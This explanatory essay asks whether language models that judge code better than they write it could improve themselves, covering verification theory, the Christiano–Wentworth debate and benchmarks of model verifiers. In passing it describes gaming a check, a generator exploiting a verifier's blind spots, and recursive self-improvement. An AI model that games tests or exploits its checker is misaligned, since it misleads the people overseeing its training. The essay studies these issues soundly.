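# Could language models that check code better than they write it improve themselves?

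## What does it mean to check code better than writing it, and to improve by doing so?

A language model is a program that produces text, including code, piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before. Such a model would improve itself at coding if it became a better programmer through its own work, without people supplying new lessons. One proposal for how this could happen starts from the fact that people often need less skill to check an answer than to find it, as with a sudoku. If the same holds for models and code, a model judges programs more reliably than it writes them, and training could exploit the difference.

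Programming suits this kind of self-improvement for two reasons. First, a computer can run a program, which reveals many errors without anyone having to find them by reading the code. Second, AI systems consist largely of code, so a model that programs better might also help build its successor. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May, though this figure doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research.

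The argument for improvement by checking has four steps, and each is open to doubt on its own grounds:

1. A model judges code better than it writes it. Is checking code easier than writing it in general, and do today's models in fact do it better?
2. The model's judgement selects good code from the many programs it writes. How much can selection add, and where would the gains stop?
3. Training on the selected code makes the model write better code. What happens when a computer does the checking, and what happens when the model does it?
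4. The better model repeats the process. Do the gains continue, and can a better programmer also improve the program that runs it, or speed up the research that produces new models?

Selection is the step where a machine takes over from a person. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) quotes a technical paper's claim that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". Companies have a motive to accept the substitute whether or not it is good. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once its models produced more code than people could comfortably read.

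Some practitioners already believe that language models check code better than they write it, or something close to that. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Antonia Davison asked two of her colleagues at IBM about an experiment by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI assistants than without them. PJ Hagerty, IBM's AI Advocacy Lead, said the assistants would fit best in testing and quality assurance, "once they become stable, trustable and useful". He argued that writing code is creative and the assistants miss its nuance, whereas checking follows more general rules. The other colleague, Distinguished Engineer Chris Hay, drew no such contrast and stressed how much newer models had improved. Hagerty was making a conditional forecast, and he offered no measurements. He also didn't say what kind of checking he meant,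 and the kinds differ a good deal.

### Reading, running and proving

Here is a short function, in the language Python, that ought to return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The bug is in the line `best = 0`. The function replaces that 0 only when it finds a larger number, so for the list −5, −2 it returns 0, which isn't in the list. Changing the line to `best = numbers[0]` fixes the function for every non-empty list.

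A reader, human or model, can find the bug without running the code, by following the lines and working out what would happen with an unusual list. This depends on how carefully the reader checks, and the bug is easy to miss because the function looks correct and works on the lists that come to mind first.

Running tests gives a verdict that doesn't depend on a reader's judgment. A test pairs an input with the right answer. Given 3, 1, 2, for example, the function should return 3, and it does. It also returns the right answer for every other list that contains a zero or a positive number, so a hundred such tests would not reveal the bug. A single list of only negative numbers would reveal it, if somebody thought to include one.

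A proof covers all lists at once. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the function should do. Here, the result must be a member of the list, and no member may exceed it. In the repaired function, `best` starts as the first number, and the loop replaces it whenever it meets a larger one. So at every stage `best` is one of the numbers seen so far, and none of those exceeds it. By the end, the loop has seen the whole list, so the result meets the specification. This proof fails for the faulty function because `best` starts at 0, which may not be in the list, and a proof checker (a program that verifies each inference mechanically) would reject it. But if the person writing the specification forgot the first condition and required only that no member exceed the result, the faulty function would meet the specification for every list, and the proof checker would rightly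 accept a proof of that.

Running tests and checking proofs are outside checks because the model does not decide the result. A self-check is one in which the model reads code and judges it. Tests that the model wrote also count as self-checks, even though a computer runs them, because a model that overlooked negative numbers when writing the function may well overlook them again when writing the tests.

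The example also shows two ways a check can fail. If the tests don't include an all-negative list, the faulty function is a convincing error, meaning an incorrect program that passes the check just as a correct one would. A function that always returned 3 would also pass the first test, which is an example of gaming the check, or satisfying it without doing the task.

### How good a checker is

The generator is the model that writes the code, and the verifier is the model, test suite or proof checker that accepts or rejects it. One model can fill both roles.

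A verifier's quality takes two numbers to describe. The true accept rate is the share of correct programs that it accepts, and the false accept rate is the share of incorrect programs that it accepts. Either number alone is worthless, since a verifier that accepts everything has a perfect true accept rate. Write p for the share of the generator's programs that are correct, t for the true accept rate and f for the false accept rate. Then the share of accepted programs that are correct is

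pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If 30 of 100 programs are correct, a verifier with t = 90% and f = 20% accepts 27 of the correct programs and 14 of the 70 incorrect ones. Filtering therefore raises the share of correct programs from 30% to 66% (27 of 41). If f were 90% instead, the verifier would accept 27 correct programs and 63 incorrect ones, and filtering would leave the share at 30%.

Comparing a model's accuracy at checking code with its accuracy at writing code is a poor way to tell which it does better. A verifier that guesses at random on an even mix of correct and incorrect programs is right half the time, while a generator that solves hard problems half the time may be very capable. If nine in ten programs are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is right 90% of the time but never identifies a correct program. Researchers therefore also measure the generation-verification gap, which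 is how much a model's output improves when its own verdicts are used to filter or reweight that output.

Published figures often cover only one of the two rates. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the codebase. The company estimated in retrospect that such reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which implies a false accept rate of about two thirds on those bugs. They are hard cases, because the engineers who wrote the code had already missed them. The estimate doesn't cover how many sound changes the reviewer lets through, which also affects the quality of the filter.

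Two numbers also describe the generator. Success on one attempt is the chance that a single program is correct, and coverage is the chance that at least one of several programs is correct. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, coverage over k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 97% for p = 30% and ten attempts. Coverage is lower when the chance of success varies between problems, as it does in practice. A model that solves half of its problems 60% of the time and the other half never also averages 30%, but its coverage can't exceed 50% with any number of attempts. Coverage limits how often selection can succeed, because no verifier can pick a correct program from a batch that contains none.

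### What can improve

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, typically billions of numbers set during training. To train the model on an example program, the training procedure computes the probability that the model gives each piece of the program, given the pieces before it, and adjusts every weight slightly to raise that probability. (In symbols, it reduces −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where the x's are the pieces.) Over many examples, the model comes to write programs like the ones it trained on, including their faults. In a filter-and-train loop, the model writes many programs, the verifier keeps some, the model trains on those, and the cycle repeats. With the figures above, 14 of every 41 programs it trained on would be wrong.

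Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores, without example answers. The model attempts a problem several times, the verifier scores each attempt, and the update to the weights makes high-scoring attempts more probable and, in the usual versions, low-scoring ones less probable. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and provide no basis for updating the weights, which is one reason coverage matters in training. When the score comes from an automatic check of the answer, engineers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Salvaggio credits it with a number of recent gains in coding and mathematics, but adds that skill at tasks a machine can grade does not imply the other abilities that exponential self-improvement would require.

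A scaffold is the ordinary program around a model that gives it prompts, tools and memory. It might run tests on each draft, return any error message to the model and prompt it to try again. The same model often produces better programs with a good scaffold than with a poor one, but the gain disappears without the scaffold because the model's weights have not changed. A coding agent is a model together with its scaffold, and since the scaffold is code, the agent could in principle rewrite it.

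Improvement could also extend beyond the model and its scaffold to the research process that produces new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) follows the research group Epoch AI in dividing that process into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Writing code belongs to the building phase, so a model could become a far better programmer while people continued to choose the experiments. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Some researchers would rather keep people in that role. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue for building systems that get better at doing research together with humans, which they consider safer and easier to achieve.

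*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, criticises terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" for conflating very different ambitions. It sorts the work by what the system improves: its behaviour in use, its policy through training, the research process, or its evaluator. Here the evaluator is the verifier. If the loop doesn't improve the verifier too, the generator can still exploit the verifier's old blind spots as it changes.

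### One gain, many gains and recursion

Suppose a model gets 30% of problems right. Filtering its output might raise the share of correct programs that reach the user to 40%, a one-off gain. Repeated training on filtered output might add 8 percentage points, then 4, then 2, with each round adding half as much as the one before. Even if that loop ran forever, the total gain would never exceed 16 points.

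Self-improvement is recursive when each improved system is better at making the next improvement. A filter-and-train loop would be recursive if training also improved the model's judgement, so that it chose better examples in the next round. Even then, progress might not accelerate, because the gains could shrink if the remaining improvements became harder to find faster than the system got better at finding them. Two researchers at METR (2026) and seven other economists worked through simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. METR took up the subject because it wanted to know whether to expect an acceleration.

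The classic statement of the idea makes a much larger claim. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His premise is much stronger than the first step of the checking argument, which requires only that a model judge code better than it writes code. Good's machine already excels at every intellectual activity, presumably including telling better designs from worse ones.

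Eliezer Yudkowsky later made recursive self-improvement (RSI) a central concern of research on AI alignment, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI*. By 2026 companies were using the phrase in announcements, with several meanings. In June, Anthropic used it to mean an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which the company said did not yet exist. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), also from June, used the looser wording "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI", and OpenAI said it already saw early signs of this. By September OpenAI was describing RSI as a matter of degree, with "full RSI" still ahead. In January, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) had applied the term to models that keep learning after their training ends, which doesn't require them to build a successor.

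Some companies count any use of AI feedback in making models as self-improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process, Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told them that self-improvement in the weaker sense had been happening for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Elon Musk said of xAI's Grok models that "every successive model is built by the one before it", then conceded that the process was not yet fully automated.

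The looser sense of self-improvement still matters in practice. In December, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) that Anthropic had announced it would wait two weeks before using any new advanced model to create successors. If only full autonomy counted as self-improvement, there would have been nothing to delay. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system meets the strict sense, in which a system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

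Some experiments fall between the two senses. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, an AI system that modestly raised another model's benchmark results over four rounds, using what it learned in each round to plan the next. The article counts this as a limited form of recursive self-improvement although, as the article describes it, the system improved a different model rather than itself. Peter Bentley of University College London objected in the article that a system would also have to enhance its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world. A model that learns from its own verdicts on code, while people choose the problems and run the training, would meet OpenAI's definition of June 2026 if it sped up AI development at all, but it would fall well short of Anthropic's definition and further short of Bentley's.

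## Is checking code easier than writing it?

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this difference.

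Such problems belong to a class called NP. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Formally, there is a fast procedure V such that a problem x has a solution if and only if V accepts (x, w) for some short w. In Cook's example, x is the product and w is the pair of primes.

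Nobody knows a fast way to solve many of the problems in NP, including sudoku on ever larger grids. Most computer scientists believe that no fast way exists for the hardest of them, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. Nobody has proved it, but checking in NP never has to be harder than solving, because a checker with a fast way to solve the problem could ignore the proposed answer and solve the problem itself.

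### One answer and every input

This doesn't hold for programs, because a correct program has to give a right answer for every input, not just for one problem as the pair of primes does. Checking the output for a single input may be as quick as multiplying two primes. But a function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Writing a fresh version to compare against wouldn't help, since the checker would still have to find out whether the two programs agree on every input.

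Showing that a program is wrong is much easier than showing that it is right. One failing input is enough, such as the list −5, −2 for the faulty `largest` function. The claim "this program has a bug" therefore resembles an NP problem, with the failing input as the short w (provided the program finishes running). In general, there is no such short confirmation that a program has no bugs.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program, however long it runs, can decide for every program it receives whether that program has a given property of behaviour. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

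The `largest` function shows why. Suppose a perfect checker could correctly report, for any code, whether it returns the largest number in every non-empty list. For any program Q, a programmer could write a new program that runs Q, discards the result, and then finds the largest number by the repaired method. The new program is correct if Q finishes and incorrect if Q runs forever, so the checker's report would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every Q. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself finish, and then does the opposite.

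Rice's theorem implies that, over all possible programs, no verifier that always gives an answer can have a true accept rate of 100% and a false accept rate of zero. It doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program, and the repaired `largest` has a short proof of correctness. A proof checker keeps its false accept rate at zero, relative to the specification, by refusing any program submitted without a valid proof, so it also refuses many correct programs. Because real computers have finite memory, it is possible in principle to decide whether a program running on one is correct, but this usually takes far too long to be useful.

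Tests have a more familiar limit. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The programmer Luu, in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, objects to people using this remark to argue that informal reasoning about code matters more than testing. His objection is reasonable, because reading code without finding a bug doesn't show that there are none either.

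Passing tests is still evidence that a program works. If it correctly handles 1,000 inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such inputs. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This estimate doesn't apply if an attacker is searching for an input that fails.

### Sorting a list and sharing an account

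Sorting is about as easy to check as any task in programming. The result is right if it is in order and contains the same items as the original list, each the same number of times. A few lines of Python can check both conditions:

```python
from collections import Counter

def correctly_sorted(original, result):
    in_order = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    same_items = Counter(original) == Counter(result)
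    return in_order and same_items
```

A programmer can write this check without knowing how to sort. Sorting a million numbers by comparing them takes at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case, while checking their order takes 999,999, plus a count of the items. A program can also run the check on each list it sorts, which would catch any wrong result before anyone used it, even if nobody had proved that the sorting routine always works.

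Compare a routine that withdraws money from an account, in a program that handles many requests at once:

```python
def withdraw(amount):
    global balance
    if balance >= amount:
        balance = balance - amount
        return True
    return False
```

This works with one request at a time. But suppose the account holds 100 and two requests to withdraw 80 arrive together. If both requests pass the comparison in the `if` line before either subtracts, both succeed and the account pays out 160. The bug depends on timing, so a test with these amounts may pass thousands of times before it fails. Two processes of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways.

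A programmer can easily write a function that handles two simultaneous requests correctly by putting a lock around the whole function, so that the second request waits until the first has finished. Checking someone else's version can be much harder, especially if its author left out some locks to make it faster, because the checker then has to rule out errors in every possible order of operations. The programmer can choose a design that is easy to get right, while the checker has to assess whatever code it is given. The checker could reject all code it can't follow, but that would lower its true accept rate.

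### The dispute between Christiano and Wentworth

The question matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, because people may one day have to check work that they couldn't have done themselves. Yudkowsky argued that humans couldn't verify the most consequential plans an AI might propose. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) said this was probably wrong. He wrote that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

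Paul Christiano said it is easier to verify that someone has written good software than to write it yourself, if you can try it out, get clear explanations of what they did and why, and have them write good tests too. These conditions are substantial because they require the writer to help the checker.

John Wentworth (2022) argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking seems easier than finding because people consider a biased sample of problems. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP supports only the claim that checking is easier than finding for those problems. As a counterexample, he noted that writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, is trivial, but no method can tell for every program whether it halts.

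Christiano replied that this compares making an easy example with judging a borderline one. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall by making it 12 inches tall, but verifying that a 6.0000001-inch pile is over 6 inches takes very precise instruments. Someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one they can't understand could reject it and ask for another.

A commenter on Wentworth's post offered a better example from arithmetic. It is easy to multiply two primes, but very hard to tell whether a given large number is the product of exactly two primes. This is Cook's factoring problem, except that the checker receives only the product and not the two primes. Another commenter argued that the halting example goes wrong in the same way, because whoever supplies the program gives no evidence that it halts. Checking becomes manageable again if the checker requires a proof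 and rejects any program whose proof is too hard to check. That is a good answer when the writer can be made to supply a proof, but most code today comes without one.

Wentworth didn't think asking again would work against an adversary, who would look for cases that fool both the verifier and the person using it. He thought it was easier to write secure software than to verify that software is secure. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem.

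Christiano granted that security holes are extremely hard to find, but said that a correct claim that one exists is usually easy to confirm, so another AI system could do the searching. The alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

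Christiano asked for an example of a security hole that is very hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so the lack of known ones was weak evidence. Christiano replied that researchers could look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, and could settle disputes about a security hole by carrying out the attack. He also cited results from the underhanded C competition, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and said that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

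Christiano has the stronger argument about confirming bugs, since a failing input or a working attack proves that a bug exists. But as another commenter objected, this doesn't assure anyone that a program has no bugs. People can fix each bug a model reports, but when the reports stop, they still don't know whether any bugs remain.

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he guessed that Christiano's underlying view is that checking is generally easy. That is a stronger claim than saying checking is easier than generating. For example, if a system takes a year to write and a month to audit, auditing it is easier than writing it but still hard.

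Choosing training examples requires a weaker assumption than either claim. Filtering raises the share of correct programs whenever the verifier accepts a larger fraction of the generator's correct programs than of its incorrect ones, even if the verifier misses many bugs. Whether today's models can do this has to be measured. Wentworth's point about adversaries still applies, because training on accepted programs can reinforce convincing errors even if no one intends to deceive.

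### Wei's account of when checking is easy

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the difference in difficulty between checking and solving varies by task and that people can change it. For example, he says, writing the code for a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. However, a layperson can verify only what they can see. Posting a photo doesn't reveal whether strangers can read private messages or whether the site would survive a surge of visitors.

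Wei also gives examples where checking an answer is as hard as producing it, or harder. Following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one, and checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A new diet that can be proposed in a sentence takes years to evaluate.

Wei's account is useful for code because he observes that work done beforehand can make checking easier. Reading programs is tedious, but once someone has written tests with good coverage of the possible inputs, a computer can check any number of attempts. Suppose the tests take five hours to write and reading one program takes fifteen minutes. The tests save time from the twenty-first program onward, and a filter-and-train loop may check thousands. The saving is worthwhile only if the tests are good, and test suites are often flawed.

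From this Wei derives what he calls verifier's law: how easily people can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

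Code with automatic tests clearly has the second and third properties. The first and fourth depend on whether the tests capture what people want. A pass or fail result doesn't rank solutions, but Wei notes that averaging over many examples gives a continuous score.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks are therefore a selected sample, which is also Wentworth's complaint about NP. They show that AI can make progress on easy-to-check tasks, but establishing that progress is proportional to ease of checking would require a comparable set of hard-to-check tasks.

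### Checking against what?

Every check needs a statement of what the code should do. One sentence is enough for sorting, but nobody has written a complete statement for most software, and the person who wants the program may not have thought through the details. Even a formal proof needs a specification, and writing the specification can take as much work as writing the program.

In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to make specifications readable for people who can't program. They worked with Ansible, a language for setting up remote computers, and built a verifier called Astrogator. It takes a request in a restricted form of English with an exact meaning, such as "move file from remote" followed by the file's location. It then works out how a generated program would change the remote computer, using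 symbols for anything not known in advance, and compares those changes with the request.

Even short requests can be ambiguous. "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" might mean copying the file within a remote computer, sending it there from the controlling computer, or fetching it from there. Researchers who gave this request to six language models meant the first, but all six wrote code for the second. The researchers concluded that only the user can confirm that a specification matches the user's intent.

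The main experiment used 21 tasks and a formal request for each, all written by hand. Six models each wrote ten programs per task, and 334 of the 1,260 programs (26.5%) were correct. That share is a poor guide to current models, because five of the six were small and the other was a version of GPT-4. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs (a true accept rate of 83%) and 70 of the 926 incorrect ones (a false accept rate of 8%). Keeping only the accepted programs therefore raised the share that were correct from 26.5% to 79.8%.

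Most of the 70 incorrect programs passed because the request left something unspecified. Sixty-one would have done what was requested if extra assumptions had held on the test computers. Some, for example, made a nonexistent user the owner of a new directory. Another seven did what was requested but also did something harmful, such as restarting a computer unnecessarily. These passed because Astrogator allows additional actions. Only the last two used Ansible features that the verifier mishandled.

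Of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted, 49 were for a single task, copying a file within the remote computer. The models' programs copied the file from the controlling computer instead, which would work only if the file there had the right contents. Without that task, 93% of the accepted programs would have been correct. Astrogator reports such assumptions so that a user can reject them, but in the experiment no user reviewed them, and it accepted every program that satisfied the formal request. The 79.8% therefore measures the verifier without the human step that the researchers consider essential.

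The task statement can also be too narrow. Of the 57 correct programs that Astrogator rejected, 39 used a valid alternative that it didn't recognise, such as a web address without ".git" at the end. The other 18 used features it didn't support.

The result has two limitations. Councilman and colleagues had too many programs to inspect by hand, so they decided which were correct mainly by running tests, which they acknowledge can be imperfect. They also expect the method to suit specialised languages such as Ansible better than general ones such as Python, where requests would have to cover far more concepts.

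The researchers think a language model could translate ordinary requests into formal specifications, but they warn against trusting the translation, since a mistake could lead to code being proven correct for the wrong task. If a model wrote its own specifications in a filter-and-train loop, a proof checker would still verify every inference, but judging whether the code did what people wanted would depend partly on the model checking its own work.

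## Do today's models judge code better than they write it?

A model can judge code correctly by luck but hardly ever writes a correct program that way, so its accuracy at judging isn't directly comparable with its accuracy at writing. Its judging accuracy is evidence of judgement only if it exceeds the best score the model could get by giving every program the same verdict. If two thirds of the programs are wrong, for example, calling all of them wrong scores 66.7%.

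A fair test would have the same model write and judge code on the same problems, with the same tools and similar amounts of computation. It would compare the accuracy of the model's verdicts with that of always giving the same verdict, whichever is right more often. It would also separate the problems the model can solve from those it can't, because a model that can solve a problem can easily judge other solutions by writing its own program and comparing the outputs on many inputs.

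The value of this shortcut is easy to estimate. Say the model solves a problem with probability s. When its own program is right, comparing outputs gives the right verdict on nearly any other program. When its own program is wrong, its outputs will usually differ from the other program's whether that one is right or wrong, so the model rejects everything. Its accuracy is therefore about

ps + (1 − p).

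If a third of the programs are correct and the model solves 60% of the problems, this gives 87% accuracy, even if the model has no skill at judging beyond its skill at writing. To show that judging is easier for it than writing, a model would have to do better than that, for instance by judging programs well on problems it can't solve.

### Studies from 2023 to 2025

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that AI models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need first. Its language experiments compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people at producing responses and at picking the right response from several candidates. They used 13 datasets, including dialogues, summaries and common-sense questions. On 10 datasets, at least one model beat people at producing responses but lost to them at picking, and on 7 both models did. Picking was much harder when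 the wrong candidates were only subtly wrong. For one set of summaries, GPT-4's accuracy was 100% when the wrong candidates were off topic and 19% when they were close to the right one.

The hypothesis is that a model judges worse than a person who writes equally well. That could be true even of a model that judges far better than it writes, so the hypothesis doesn't settle whether today's models judge code better than they write it. Also, none of the datasets involved code.

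In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) directly tested how well models judge code. They collected "counterfeits", which are incorrect model-written programs that pass a weak check, such as a tenth of the tests. Each problem had five correct programs and five counterfeits, so guessing would score 50%. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 scored about 60%, and they were much worse at recognising counterfeits than at recognising correct programs. GPT-4 scored about 80% and wasn't biased towards accepting programs as correct.

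The weaker models seemed to judge a program by what it was meant to do rather than what it did. Given a counterfeit and an input, but no description of the problem, they often predicted the output of a correct program. GPT-3.5 also approved a function that was supposed to check that every opening bracket had a closing bracket after it but only counted the two kinds of bracket. Yet when Gu and colleagues asked it to write the function, it took into account that the closing bracket had to come later.

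Gu and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy at judging programs hardly depended on how often it could solve the problem itself. If the models had been judging by solving the problem and comparing answers, they would have judged better on the problems they found easy. So judging seemed to be a separate ability from solving, but the models were poor at it. They judged other models' counterfeits about as badly as their own. When told only that a program was wrong, they were usually less likely to fix it than to write a correct one from scratch.

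Models that reason at length before answering were much better judges. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models 5,352 pairs of answers to contest problems and asked which answer in each pair was right. The answers were programs, repairs to programs, or test cases, and guessing would again score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82.1%, while general-purpose models without long reasoning stayed below 60%. However, the general-purpose models were told to write their own answer first and compare the candidates with it, so their scores partly measure how well they write code.

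Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right program in 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 73% of the pairs it had written itself. Other judges also tended to do worse on Gemini's programs, so the gap may not be due to Gemini missing its own mistakes in particular. Each pair includes an incorrect program, and a stronger model probably fails on harder problems and makes subtler mistakes.

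These verdicts were also unstable. Swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy by as much as 14 percentage points. When ten of the models scored programs one at a time from 1 to 5, which is closer to what a filter does, about half of the pairs tied. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes using models to judge code as promising but fragile, because the decisions depend on the model, the task format and the prompt. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to find fault with correct code, so a longer prompt isn't a safe remedy.

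A model can pick the right one of two answers by luck, but it is very unlikely to guess an input that makes a program fail if few inputs trigger the bug. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models 324 incorrect programs from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked for a script that prints a failing input. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded for fewer than 9% of the programs, although the researchers estimated that it could solve about 48% of the same problems. Letting it run code didn't help.

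That comparison favours writing. Sinha and colleagues estimated the 48% from the model's reported contest rating and the problems' difficulty ratings, rather than measuring it. They also chose incorrect programs whose bugs were unusually well hidden, preferring those that had passed every official test before another contestant found an input that broke them, and removing those that random inputs could break. Even so, when o3-mini also received a correct solution, it still broke only 9.3% of the programs, so inability to solve the problems can't have been the main obstacle.

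Models have since become far better at this. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, built a benchmark from real submissions to the Universal Online Judge, another contest site. It includes 1,046 programs that had passed the standard tests before a user broke them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, found that GPT-5.5 could break 77% of these and Claude Opus 4.8 could break 67%, both without running any code. Sinha and colleagues used different programs, so the rise from 9% isn't an exact measure of progress, but it is large enough to show that the older figure no longer describes strong models.

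### The 900 programs of USACO-Judge

All 1,046 of those programs are wrong, so a model could get every verdict right by rejecting them all. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, rejected 88% of them but could break only 11%. To measure verdicts properly, Deng and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Amazon built a benchmark that also contains correct programs.

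USACO-Judge has 900 programs for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. Five human competitors and five language models wrote the programs. The easy tier has 270 programs for 18 problems from the lower divisions (Bronze and Silver), and the hard tier has 630 programs for 21 problems from the higher divisions. In each tier, one third of the programs pass the official tests. The wrong programs range from nearly correct to failing most tests.

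A verifier receives the problem statement and one program. It returns a verdict and, if it rejects the program, a script that should generate a failing input. A separate judge then checks that the input obeys the rules of the problem and that the program really fails on it. The percentages below are the share of right verdicts and the share of wrong programs that the verifier broke:

| Verifier | Verdicts, easy | Verdicts, hard | Broken, easy | Broken, hard |
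|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Without tools** | | | | |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4 | 64.6 | 32.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 66.9 | 33.9 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.9 | 68.7 | 55.0 | 41.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 85.3 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 58.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.1 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8 | 82.4 | 94.5 | 87.6 |
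| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.7 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 |
| **With tools** | | | | |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85.6 | 65.3 | 79.4 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.3 | 77.6 | 92.8 | 65.3 |
| Arbiter | 94.2 | 84.5 | 96.6 | 79.4 |

On the hard tier, the verdicts of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were about as accurate as rejecting every program, and those of Qwen3.6 were slightly less accurate. Such verdicts can still help select training data, whereas rejecting every program would leave nothing to train on. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 50% of the correct programs on that tier and about 25% of the wrong ones, the latter inferred from its other published figures. Keeping only the programs it accepted would raise the share of correct ones from 33% to 50%.

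The strong models erred mostly by rejecting correct code. On the hard tier, GPT-5.5 accepted 80% of the correct programs and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 68%. In a filter, this does less harm than accepting bad code, because the model can write another program to replace a rejected one. But the filter may remove correct programs of a particular kind, such as those that use an unusual method, leaving them out of the training examples.

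Deng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6 solve problems from the same contests, which permits something close to a fair test. On the 21 problems of the hard tier, GPT-OSS-120B's first programs averaged 34 points out of 100 and Qwen3.6's averaged 28. These averages include partial credit, so the share of problems fully solved is lower. Taking them as the values of s anyway, solving and comparing would give the right verdict at most 78% and 76% of the time. The two models' actual verdicts were right 67% and 65% of the time. (GPT-OSS-120B couldn't run code when judging, so it could not really have compared outputs.)

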